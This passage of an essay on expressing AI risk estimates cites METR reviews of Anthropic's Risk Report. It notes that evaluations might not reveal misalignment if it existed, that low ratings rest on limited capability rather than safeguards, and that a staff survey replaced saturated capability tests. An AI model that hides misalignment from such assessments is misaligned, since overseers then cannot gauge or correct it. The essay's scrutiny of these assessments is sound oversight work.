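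Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the rating for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the case for confidently ruling out misalignment "far from adequate" and weren't confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

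That last doubt matters most for a decision. If an assessment would probably have come out as "low" whether the risk was low or high, it is like the test that is right 60% of the time, and an official shouldn't change course because of it. The reason for the rating also matters, because a rating based on limited capability will expire when the next model is more capable, while one based on good safeguards might last longer. Neither "low" nor a percentage conveys that reason by itself.

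Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

A risk estimate given in words can also make thin evidence look solid. Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own had become too easy by early 2026, so for its February report the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The survey largely determined how capable, and therefore how risky, the company judged its models to be. If Anthropic had written "0.1%, based mostly on a survey of 16 employees", few readers would have missed how thin the evidence was.

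A company that fears false precision could give a bound instead of a point estimate. "We are confident that the risk from this model over the next year is below 1%" is a much weaker claim than "the risk is 0.3%", but an official whose break-even point is 2% could still act on it. An official whose break-even point is 0.2% would know that the assessment doesn't settle the matter, and could ask what it would take to find out more.
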